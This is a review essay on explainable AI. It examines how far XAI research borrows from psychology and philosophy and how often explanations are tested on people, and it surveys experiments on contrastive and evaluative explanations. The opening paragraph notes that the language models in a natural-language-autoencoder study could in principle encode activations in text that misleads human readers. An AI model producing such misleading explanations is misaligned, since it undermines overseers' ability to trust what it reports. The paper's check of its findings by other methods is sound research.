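An explanation can also be written in human language without its accuracy being judged by how people explain things. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal numbers in plain text, and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry some information about the numbers. But it does not directly reward readable or faithful text, and the two models could in principle use words in a way that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods instead of relying on whether the descriptions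 sounded right.

### What remains in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate would reject the missed-payment explanation. It is least clear whether Esposito would, since she does not require an explanation to reveal how the machine worked. The others disagree mainly about what a designer needs to know about people and when the designer needs to know it.

Jessica Hullman's argument in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* partly supports both sides. Most explanations are computed from the details of a case and the model's output. An ideally rational person who already had those details, and knew how they related to outcomes, would learn nothing from the explanation. Such explanations can therefore help only because real people don't get everything they could from the details, so facts about people are essential. But the facts Hullman asks for come from decision theory: what choice the person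 faces, what they know, and what counts as choosing well. A refused applicant, for instance, has to decide whether changing something is worth the effort. Before testing an explanation, researchers should calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the details of each case, because if the gain is small, no explanation of those details can help much.

By this standard, proving that an explanation is faithful is not enough, because a faithful explanation may not help anyone act. It is also not enough for people to find an explanation intuitive, so a designer could follow all of Miller's advice and still fail. Hullman's approach requires user studies, but a researcher could carry it out without reading much about how people explain things to each other.

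Researchers also disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure that would show when a method is good enough for practical use. Oh accepts approximations in science because experiments can later correct them, but a defendant may have no later chance to correct an error. The threshold therefore depends partly on who will rely on the explanation and how a mistake would harm them, and measuring the model cannot determine either.

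The sharpest practical disagreement is over the order of work. Miller would start from what the user is asking. Herman suggests producing the most accurate explanation first and adapting it to the user afterwards, which would let researchers check the first stage without recruiting participants. But the first stage may already have determined which question the explanation answers. Suppose the applicant asks why a colleague with the same income and debt, but one more year in the job, scored 5 and got the loan. If the first stage compared the applicant with the average, debt is the largest item on the list, and a designer who shortens the list to its largest item will answer "debt" when the right answer is the extra year.

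## How much the field now cites and tests

Miller and colleagues based their 2017 criticism on 17 relevant papers from a workshop's reading list. Later reviewers have gone through hundreds or thousands of papers. One team found user studies in 22% of XAI papers and another in 0.7%, but the two figures have different denominators, and the search behind the smaller one probably missed most of the user studies. Reviewers have paid less attention to how much the field borrows from the social sciences, and most of what they know about it comes from reference lists.

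### Borrowing from psychology and philosophy

Researchers who run user studies already care how people respond to explanations, so their papers are a good place to look for citations of psychology. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) collected 97 such papers from five years of nine conferences, four on AI and machine learning and five on human-computer interaction or the social effects of computing. The papers mostly cited work on image-recognition networks, recommender systems and explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, and many cited the GDPR. Only a few of the cited works concerned cognition. Rong and colleagues conclude that user studies use hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences.

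This agrees with the 2017 scan, in which all four on-topic papers that tested explanations on people scored zero for borrowing. It also extends the criticism to specialists in human-computer interaction, who have a better reputation for drawing on the social sciences than the people who invent methods. But Rong and colleagues did not separate the two groups' references, so their overall results would not show whether papers from the human-computer interaction conferences cite much more psychology than the rest.

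Some of these researchers did borrow psychologists' measuring tools. Five of the 97 papers measured mental workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and the most common ready-made questionnaire for trust was designed for research on automation. These tools improve a test without changing what the researchers test. For example, a team could measure precisely how tiring it is to read a list of 100 features without asking whether anyone wanted the list.

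Alon Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* covers 5,199 XAI papers of every kind from before 2023, including those without user studies. Jacovi assigned each author to the field in which they had published most, and counted a paper as a collaboration if its authors came from different fields. The share of collaborations rose over time, apart from an outlier in 2016. XAI papers also increasingly cited XAI papers from other fields.

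Neither trend is much evidence about psychology in particular. A computer scientist who writes with a radiologist counts the same as one who writes with a psychologist, and the number of medical XAI papers grew exponentially. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI researchers in general relied more and more on other disciplines. Jacovi did not compare XAI with other AI topics, so XAI may simply have changed along with the rest of AI.

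In Jacovi's data, XAI papers in computer science cite XAI papers in psychology more often than the reverse, whereas those in medicine cite computer science more often than they are cited by it. The size of computer science doesn't explain these imbalances. If papers cited each other at random, citations in the two directions would be about equal, because a larger field has both more papers that can cite and more that can be cited.

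The field labels, which Jacovi took from Semantic Scholar, are a bigger problem. The ten "psychology" papers that computer-science XAI cites most include two technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks, so citations to them are counted as computer science drawing on psychology. Four of the ten are about how people explain things, including Hilton's work on conversation and a survey by Lombrozo. Together, these four receive about 3% of computer-science XAI's citations to psychology.

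Citations to philosophy are more concentrated, with ten works receiving 32% of them. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* comes first with 6.4%, so computer scientists are at least citing work on foils. A 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gets 3.5%, even though Miller and colleagues had advised XAI researchers against relying on its model. In this model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A lender could satisfy it by printing its formula next to the applicant's three figures, since the score of 4 follows from them, but the applicant would still have no way to choose among the figures.

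However, researchers may cite a work without using it or even agreeing with it. Reference lists are better evidence of what they have heard of, and computer scientists in XAI have heard of this literature. Miller's survey is among the ten computer-science works they cite most, with roughly a quarter to a third as many citations as the paper that introduced LIME.

XAI researchers who know the criticism don't seem to test their explanations differently, though the evidence is thin. Suh and colleagues found that only 11 of 253 XAI papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement cited the 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues. Six of the 11 tested their explanations on people, almost the same rate as in the whole group. Suh and colleagues also plan to score a larger set of papers for borrowing from the social sciences.

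Johs, Agosto and Weber (2021), in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether XAI researchers use the detailed methods that social scientists have developed for interviewing people and analysing what they say. They gathered 22 papers, mainly from AI and computer-science venues, in which researchers had collected answers in words as part of a user study. For each paper they recorded any theory behind the study, the general approach, and how the researchers collected and analysed the data.

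Eleven of the 22 papers named a theory or framework, but Johs and colleagues counted frameworks from any field, including one that is itself an XAI algorithm. Only about three of the 11 came from research on human psychology: Malle's work on how people explain behaviour, a theory of how experts form mental models, and a framework for predicting when people will rely on automation. Four papers named a methodological approach, and eight named a way of analysing the answers. Most relied on open-ended questionnaires, and none used observation or focus groups. The LIME paper, one of the 22, named neither a theory nor an approach.

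Johs and colleagues did not try to cover every paper and excluded some relevant methods, such as asking participants to think aloud. A longer version, *Explainable artificial intelligence and social science*, repeats their main recommendation to bring in social science experts. The 22 papers suggest a practical reason for this, which is that an engineer who has never analysed an interview may not know that there are more than 30 recognised ways of coding one, or that readers need to know which one the researchers used.

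### Why the figures for testing differ

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, produced the 22%. It and the main rival figures have these denominators:

| Review | Papers it counted | Share that tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an XAI method at 12 computer-science conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
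| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 mainly about explainability at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues, full set | 18,254 with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, subset | 237 whose abstracts also had phrases such as "human evaluation" | 54% |

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of conference papers for words beginning with "explain" or "interpret" and read the relevant papers. Of those introducing a method, 33% supported it only with anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked right, and another 58% used some quantitative measure. About 69 papers (22%) included a user study. About 16 of those, or around one in twenty of all the papers introducing a method, tested it with experts in the field where it would be used, such as doctors or lawyers. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where machine-learning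 researchers often put extra experiments, so the true share may be a little higher.

The number of papers with user studies grew quickly, but their share stayed near 20% from 2016 to 2020, so about four in five papers on new methods still did not test them with users. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with XAI user studies, including 6 from 2018, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021.

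Moshkovitz and colleagues report a share half as large for more recent papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This may not mean that testing has declined, because the two reviews differ in several other ways. For example, Nauta and colleagues also covered conferences on language, computer vision, data mining and the web. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked two of those conferences in 2025, they found user studies in 19% of papers on computer vision and 20% of those on language, close to the older figure. But the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 5 papers out of 26 and 11 out of 56, so the share for computer vision could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 40%.

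The subject matter has changed too. In the newer set, 31% of papers are about concept-based explanations, which describe what a model has learned in terms of concepts such as "stripes", and 19% are about mechanistic interpretability. A mechanistic interpretability researcher working out how a network adds numbers may have no user in mind. If such papers have become more common, the overall share of papers with user studies would fall even if researchers who explain decisions to users ran them as often as before.

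Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model read the papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They checked 25 of its answers by hand, about one per question, and agreed with 88%. So few checks are weak evidence of how accurate the answers on user studies are, though the results are similar across the six conferences, ranging from 9% to 11%. The best way to find out whether testing has declined would be to calculate the share for the same three conferences in the earlier data, which Nauta and colleagues have put online.

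The figure of 0.7% needs more correction than either of these. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Their first search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and returned 18,254 papers. Their second kept only the 253 papers that also had a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each paper, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

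The second search did not include the words "study" or "participant", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 60 participants" unless the abstract also contained a phrase like "human evaluation". Because "user study" is the most common name for this kind of research, the search probably missed a great many papers.

Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the second search dropped, yet the calculation counts all of them as untested. Suh and colleagues go further, writing that for every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans, fewer than eight provide empirical evidence. They could not have known this without reading some of those papers. An article by their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, presented the comparison as a finding about approximately 1,000 real papers. In the same article, Ashley Suh says the team had expected a figure of 30% or 40%. The result was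 so far below this that the team had good reason to check the search against papers already known to contain user studies.

Other reviewers have found many more of these than 128. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. Rong and colleagues found 97 at just nine conferences, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 52 on saliency maps alone. Replacing 128 with 607 raises the share from 0.7% to 3.3%. Even that is probably too low, since Pičulin and colleagues are unlikely to have found every user study.

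The denominator also contains many papers that had little reason to include a user study. It includes nearly any English-language paper with the right words in its title or abstract, apart from reviews and workshop papers. For example, if a medical team uses SHAP to see which blood tests predict a disease, its paper is about the disease, and readers need evidence that the blood tests matter, which a user study would not provide. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific work of this kind does not need broader testing on people. They suppose that such work is a small minority, but they did not count it. If half of the 18,254 papers were like this and none of the 607 were, the share would double again, to almost 7%.

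Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this, reasonably pointing out that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people, which they would still consider far too few. But they could measure the error by running the second search on the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues collected. If it found one in five, the 128 papers would represent about 640, or 3.5% of the full set; if it found only one in twenty, about 2,560, or 14%.

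Suh and colleagues' other percentage, 54%, is also a poor figure for the field, because their search selected papers that mentioned evaluation or feedback, which favours those that did some. The search would also have picked up papers in which people's feedback helped to train a model. It would have missed a paper that promised "explanations any doctor can understand" but never mentioned testing. Suh and colleagues nevertheless describe the 237 papers as the ones that claim to be explainable to humans, so many news readers would take the result to mean that about half of such claims have evidence behind them.

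An estimated 10% to 20% of new methods at the leading computer-science conferences come with a user study. The share across the whole literature is lower, at about 3%, though the evidence supports only a rough estimate.

### What the tests measure

A count of user studies includes quick polls of colleagues as well as careful experiments. Of the 128 papers with user studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. Some studies had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the system was explainable. Others asked which of two explanations was better when one had obvious faults, such as grammatical errors.

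Pičulin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their larger collection. They argue that most of the user studies have faults such as poor reproducibility, no discussion of limitations, and no comparison with a baseline or placebo explanation. The participants and settings also tended to differ from those the system was meant for.

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the decision. For example, a lender could give half of its rejected applicants a real SHAP chart and the other half a chart with bars of random length. If both groups said they understood the decision equally well, the real chart had not helped them understand it. Without the second group, the lender would see only that most applicants were satisfied. People can be impressed by explanations they don't understand. In an experiment with three robots by Ehsan and colleagues,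 some participants thought a robot was intelligent because they could not follow its numbers.

Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them, because the two measures often disagree. Rong and colleagues distinguish subjective understanding, which researchers measure with a questionnaire, from objective understanding, which they measure with a task. A common task is to predict what the model will do in a new case. Applicants who understood the lender's formula, for example, could say whether a friend with given figures would get a loan. Rong and colleagues classify 22 of the 97 papers as measuring subjective understanding and 25 as measuring objective understanding, with nine doing both. Thirty-one measured trust, in several cases by asking participants to rate a single statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation".

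Trust and satisfaction can matter in their own right. A hospital may reasonably want to know whether doctors will accept a system before it pays for one. But a higher trust rating is desirable only if the system deserves it, and some researchers check this by recording how often participants follow the system when it is wrong as well as when it is right. A study that measures only trust can't show whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them, which was Herman's worry about user studies in general.

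In the review by Nauta and colleagues, one of the two properties that researchers most often measured without participants was coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe. For example, a team might compare a heatmap of a scan with the area a radiologist marked. This tests plausibility, and an unfaithful heatmap could pass. In the newer papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56% reported tests of faithfulness. The two reviews sorted papers differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but anyone persuaded by Jacovi and Goldberg should welcome it. A faithfulness test can check something that a user study can't establish, though it doesn't show that anybody understood the explanation.

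Practice outside published papers looks much the same. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked whether their explanations were correct, four mentioned a user study. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had not checked. Fifteen of the 34 said they had found it hard to understand the results themselves or to explain them to end users. This difficulty mattered because half of the respondents had intended their explanations for experts in fields other than machine learning, and ten for non-experts.

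### Where the criticism applies

The critics have good evidence that most people who invent XAI methods publish them without testing them on anyone. Two reviews that used different methods and covered different periods both found this at the leading machine-learning conferences. The critics should drop the stronger claim that almost nobody tests, because it depends on the 0.7% figure.

The evidence on testing also can't be extended to human-computer interaction, because the statistics largely leave out researchers in that field, who are the most likely to test explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work to say that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues, but they did not survey any of those venues. Nauta and colleagues left out CHI, the field's main conference. Rong and colleagues included it but collected only papers that had user studies,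 so the share of XAI papers at CHI that had one can't be calculated from their data. Suh and colleagues leave the comparison between CHI and NeurIPS for later work.

The evidence on borrowing is almost the reverse. The best evidence that the field neglects the social sciences comes from papers with user studies, many of them from human-computer interaction, and there is much less about the thousands of papers that introduce methods and test them by computer. Jacovi's figures show which works of psychology and philosophy computer scientists cite most, but not how many computer scientists cite any. The list would look the same whether a tenth of XAI papers supplied all of those citations or every paper supplied one or two.

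It is also impossible to say whether matters have improved since 2017. The 29% from the 2017 scan rests on only 14 papers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 55%. The 22% that Nauta and colleagues found for 2014–2020 is within that range, and the 11% for recent papers is just below it. There is no later figure for borrowing, because none of these reviews repeated the scoring that Miller and colleagues used.

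That missing count matters because the argument about causes depends partly on whether XAI researchers' use of psychology has kept pace with their citations of it. Researchers do now cite psychology, and Rong and colleagues' impression suggests that use has not kept pace. But their impression concerns references, so it can't show whether a paper that cites Lipton lets the user choose a foil.

Two people could fill this gap by drawing 300 papers at random from the public collection behind *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* and scoring each on whether it cites research on explanation, builds on it and tests on people. A sample of that size would give each share to within about six percentage points. Scoring the human-computer interaction papers separately would show whether specialists in users also cite psychologists. Scoring every paper on all three measures would show whether papers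 that draw on research on explanation also test on people, which the 2017 scan was too small to settle. The scorers would first have to agree on what counts as research on explanation, and should probably include the work of philosophers such as Lipton and Grice.

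## Whether explanations designed from social science work better

If explanations based on psychology and philosophy work no better than an ordinary list of feature contributions, XAI loses little by neglecting those disciplines. But an explanation can work better in several ways. A refused loan applicant might like it more, understand more because of it, or make a better decision, such as paying off enough debt before applying again. An explanation that does better in one of these ways often does no better in the others.

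### Contrastive explanations

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive explanations on 628 American adults. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. One such person was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors with others. A simulated AI recommended pilates for her. Some participants read an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of pilates. Others read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

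The second kind of explanation needs a foil, and the researchers did not want to make users supply one. They asked other online workers to choose exercises without help, trained a model on the answers, and used the most likely wrong answer as the foil. For comparison, one group got a random foil, another chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with their own choice, and a third had no AI.

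Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The scores for the last five are adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Group | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random option | 41% | 54% |
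| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

An explanation that drew a contrast with a likely mistake taught people more than the ordinary explanation did. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or about four-tenths of a question out of five. People learned how to choose exercises, though, not how the AI worked.

They did not make better decisions while they had the AI's help, getting 56% right compared with 58% for those who read ordinary explanations. Anyone who always copied the AI would have got 71% right. Contrastive explanations did not protect people from the AI's mistakes either, but the experiment was a poor test of this. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most common mistake and contrasted it with the next most common, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study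 with a fairer comparison, in which people saw reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false. Seeing both made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers.

The explanations with a random foil were also short and also compared two options, yet people learned little more from them than from the ordinary ones. This suggests that the gain from the likely foil came from addressing a mistake the reader was likely to make, as one would expect from Hilton's work. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the likely and the random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

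The results for the group that saw its own choices contrasted with the AI's fit the theory less well. A person's actual choice should be the ideal foil, but this group did not learn significantly more than those who read ordinary explanations, possibly because participants got an ordinary explanation when they had already agreed with the AI, and so saw fewer contrasts. Buçinca and colleagues tested everyone in a single session, so their study doesn't show whether the learning lasted.

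### Felt and actual understanding

How competent these participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. They rated the experience about equally whether the foil was a likely mistake or a random option, so a team choosing between the two designs based on user feedback would have had no reason to prefer the one that seemed to teach more.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports ratings of this kind. Participants saw charts from seven XAI methods, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding for all seven methods, and significantly raised their ratings of trust for six. People may have understood the charts better, or the fluent text may only have made them feel that they did.

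In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined what people got wrong when reading explanations. They interviewed nine people about three explanations of an AI system's decision on a credit-card limit: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the prediction would change as one input changed. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, some treated features of the curve as a measure of how important the input was.

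Xuan and colleagues then gave the participants a dashboard with more explanations, and a chatbot that answered questions by choosing a suitable explanation. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. This weakens the case for explanation as conversation, because a chatbot can answer the user's next question well and leave an earlier misunderstanding in place. They then built a second chatbot that first points out what the current explanation cannot show and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. It does part of what Walton's rules require, which is to check that the listener has understood, but Xuan and colleagues developed it from their interviews.

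### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller himself has become less confident that better explanations are enough. In a 2021 talk, he listed programs for credit scoring, search and rescue and other tasks in which he and his colleagues had used contrast, selection and dialogue "with good results", but his slides contain no figures. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argued that explanations often don't improve people's decisions because people pay too little attention to them. In one of his team's studies, expert board-game players mostly ignored both an AI assistant's recommendations and the explanations for them.

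Miller extended the criticism to contrastive explanation, at least when it is used to support decisions. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives, so a user who favours an alternative never sees the case for it. He compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants AI systems to be more like Prudence, and calls this approach "evaluative AI".

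Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has flu. An evaluative system would show which symptoms support flu and which count against it, and would do the same for pneumonia if the doctor asked. It might narrow the list to the most likely diseases, but it would leave the choice to the doctor. Miller bases the design on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then examine them one by one, and that good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. This research belongs to a different branch of psychology from the work on how people explain things to each other. The design also serves the person making the decision, so it could help a loan officer with a difficult application, but a refused applicant would still want to know the reason for the refusal.

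Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable. The first controlled test came from his own group. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured each piece of evidence $x$ for a hypothesis $h$ by how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

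If 60% of expensive houses are new and only 20% of other houses are, an expensive house is three times as likely to be new. Newness then has a weight of log 3, which is positive and so supports the hypothesis that a house is expensive. A negative weight would count against that hypothesis.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, ran an independent test, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a third:

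| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 375 | 290 |
| Task | Is a house's price low, medium or high? | How likely is this person to earn more than the median? | Do these 16 words contain a given theme? |
| Decisions per person | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| How often the AI was right | 50% | About 75% | 70% |
| Decisions with evidence only | Better than with a recommendation and evidence | No significant difference | No significant difference |
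| Time taken | No significant difference | Longer than with a recommendation alone | Longest of all groups |

Le and colleagues scored decisions by the squared gap between the probability people gave and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. People who saw evidence for all three price ranges averaged 0.267, and those who saw a recommendation with its evidence averaged 0.290. The first group accepted 53% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 74% in the second group, but also rejected more of its correct ones (24%, compared with 18%).

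Whether that trade is worth making depends on how accurate the AI is. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If the rates stayed the same with a better model, withholding the recommendation would prevent more errors than it caused only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. Even that threshold is too high, because someone who rejects a wrong price range may pick the other wrong one. Withholding a recommendation also doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed to the wrong price range and everyone followed it.

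Kornowicz found no benefit with a model close to that break-even point. His participants could press buttons to see SHAP values as evidence for and against a high income. Their average score was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people who had no help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and scores based on four judgements each are noisy, so the experiment does not show that the approach does harm. Only 63% of participants opened the evidence in every round, even though they could earn up to £6 for accuracy, so people who skip explanations may skip evidence too.

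In the third experiment, Benk and Miller looked at the kinds of mistakes people made. Two people can be equally accurate even if one misses real themes and the other accepts false ones. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who had no AI. Their threshold was 0.19 lower on the researchers' scale with a recommendation alone, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. For those who got evidence without a recommendation, the threshold was 0.09 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

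Benk and Miller call the effect of recommendations a hidden bias. It could matter in forensic work, where accepting a false match means accusing the wrong person. It is less clear that the effect was a bias in this task, because the baseline threshold was 1.16, where zero is neutral. People were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The shift was larger with an explanation, which supports Miller's view that explanations help persuade people to accept the machine's answer.

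*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) supports one part of Miller's proposal, that people need evidence. Participants judged an AI system's verdicts on claims and could open the documents behind each verdict. With this evidence available, they judged the verdicts successfully whichever explanation they got, although they appreciated having explanations. About two-thirds opened every document, perhaps because the documents were on the same screen. But participants also saw the AI's verdict, so the result does not support withholding it.

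It is also uncertain whether people want a system like Prudence. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But his audience just had to state a preference, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to read the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on formal models of argument, but it is a position paper.

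### The record for explanations of any kind

These results look less disappointing when compared with those for explanations in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did a task. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might emphasize explanations less and study other things, such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

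Their analysis compares experiments that also differed in many other ways, which could hide a modest benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared people who got AI advice with an explanation and people who got the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or about one percentage point if people's accuracy typically varied by ten. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

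Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases, and found no significant difference between them. This counts against the idea that counterfactuals help simply because people naturally think in contrasts. It is weaker evidence about well-chosen contrasts, because Haag sorted explanations by format, so a counterfactual with a foil nobody had in mind counted the same as one that answered the user's question. He also left out studies in which people predicted what the model would do, so his figures cover people's decisions, not their understanding of the model.

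Both reviews measured how people performed while they had the AI's help. By that measure, the contrastive explanations tested by Buçinca and colleagues did not improve decisions. They helped only after the AI was removed. That later benefit could matter more to a hospital that wants its doctors to keep their skills.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that most experiments give people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30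 standard deviations better, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. Feedback may let people learn when an explanation indicates that the AI is right. However, none of the studies varied feedback itself, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference.

Sometimes an explanation can add little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation helped. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what their own judgements already reflected. Psychology could have made the explanations in this second experiment easier to read, but not much more useful. This fits Hullman's advice to work out the possible gain before running a study.

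### Which findings have carried over

Of the features of human explanation, contrast has the best evidence of also working in AI explanations, but that evidence comes from one experiment, which found a benefit only for learning and used a foil that anticipated a likely mistake. It is less certain that fitting an explanation to the individual listener helps. Buçinca and colleagues predicted what people would choose on average, and although people's choices varied a great deal, using each person's own choice did not work better. They suggest that a model of each user might. The evidence for evaluative AI is mixed. It led to better decisions in a test by Miller's group, in which the AI was wrong half the time, but not in the independent test.

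These experiments leave several other findings untested. None of them varied whether an explanation cited something abnormal or something the person could control, and none tested Lombrozo's finding that people favour explanations with fewer causes. The contrastive explanations about exercise did cite fewer factors than the ordinary ones, but they differed in other ways too. None of the experiments tested whether minor features in a long SHAP list weaken the effect of the important ones, as Tetlock and Boettger's experiment suggests they might. Participants in the experiment by Ehsan and colleagues preferred the robot that gave reasons in everyday language, but that doesn't show they understood it better.

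Researchers could fairly easily test abnormality and control with the lender's formula. They could tell one group of refused applicants how much more income would have got them the loan, and another group how much less debt would have, which is the answer the psychology favours. They could ask which answer people preferred, then have them predict whether other applicants would be approved, and finally ask what they would do before applying again and check whether it would work.

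## What interdisciplinary collaboration has and has not changed

A computer scientist who wanted to run that test on refused applicants would benefit from finding a psychologist to work with first. Miller recommends such partnerships, as do Johs and colleagues. If computer scientists overlook assumptions that all their colleagues share, an outsider should help them notice those assumptions. Teams have tried this since the early 1990s, though the social scientists have joined at different stages and had very different levels of influence over the design.

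### A program for migraine patients

In the early 1990s a team at the University of Pittsburgh began building a program to answer migraine patients' questions about their diagnosis and treatment. The team included a neurologist, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, Bruce Buchanan, who had helped develop MYCIN, and Johanna Moore, who had worked with Paris on programs that recover from misunderstandings. The program explained a doctor's conclusions rather than an AI system's, but like an XAI method, it had to make specialised reasoning useful to people who lacked the training.

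Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995) report in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* that fieldworkers spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven sites, interviewed 12 people with migraine, and listed 166 things that patients wanted to know. The patients already knew a great deal about migraine from experience. They most wanted to know whether they had something like a brain tumour, and "What is a migraine?" was at the bottom of their concerns. The team had expected them to know little and to want textbook facts about the physiology of migraine and the drugs for it, and neurologists had agreed.

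Forsythe's *Using ethnography to build a working system* (1992), which covers the project's first year, reports that the fieldwork had already called some of the team's assumptions into question. This was early enough to change the design. The team had planned a conventional tutoring system, but came to see its task as helping doctors and patients exchange information. Patients often did not tell their doctors that they were afraid of dying, so the program addressed this fear for every user before explaining how to follow the treatment.

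In "New Bottles, Old Wine" (1996), Forsythe nevertheless argued that the designers' assumptions had survived the collaboration. Ferguson (2002), who knew her, summarises the argument in a review of her collected papers, *Studying Those Who Study Us*. According to him, the interviews suggested that domestic violence lay behind many women's migraines, but the system's builders excluded the possibility. The team included two doctors from the migraine clinic but no nurses, although the nurses spent more time with patients and had more experience teaching them. Four of the other members had migraine. They told Forsythe in private about their pain and fear and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and never contradicted the doctors, neither of whom had migraine.

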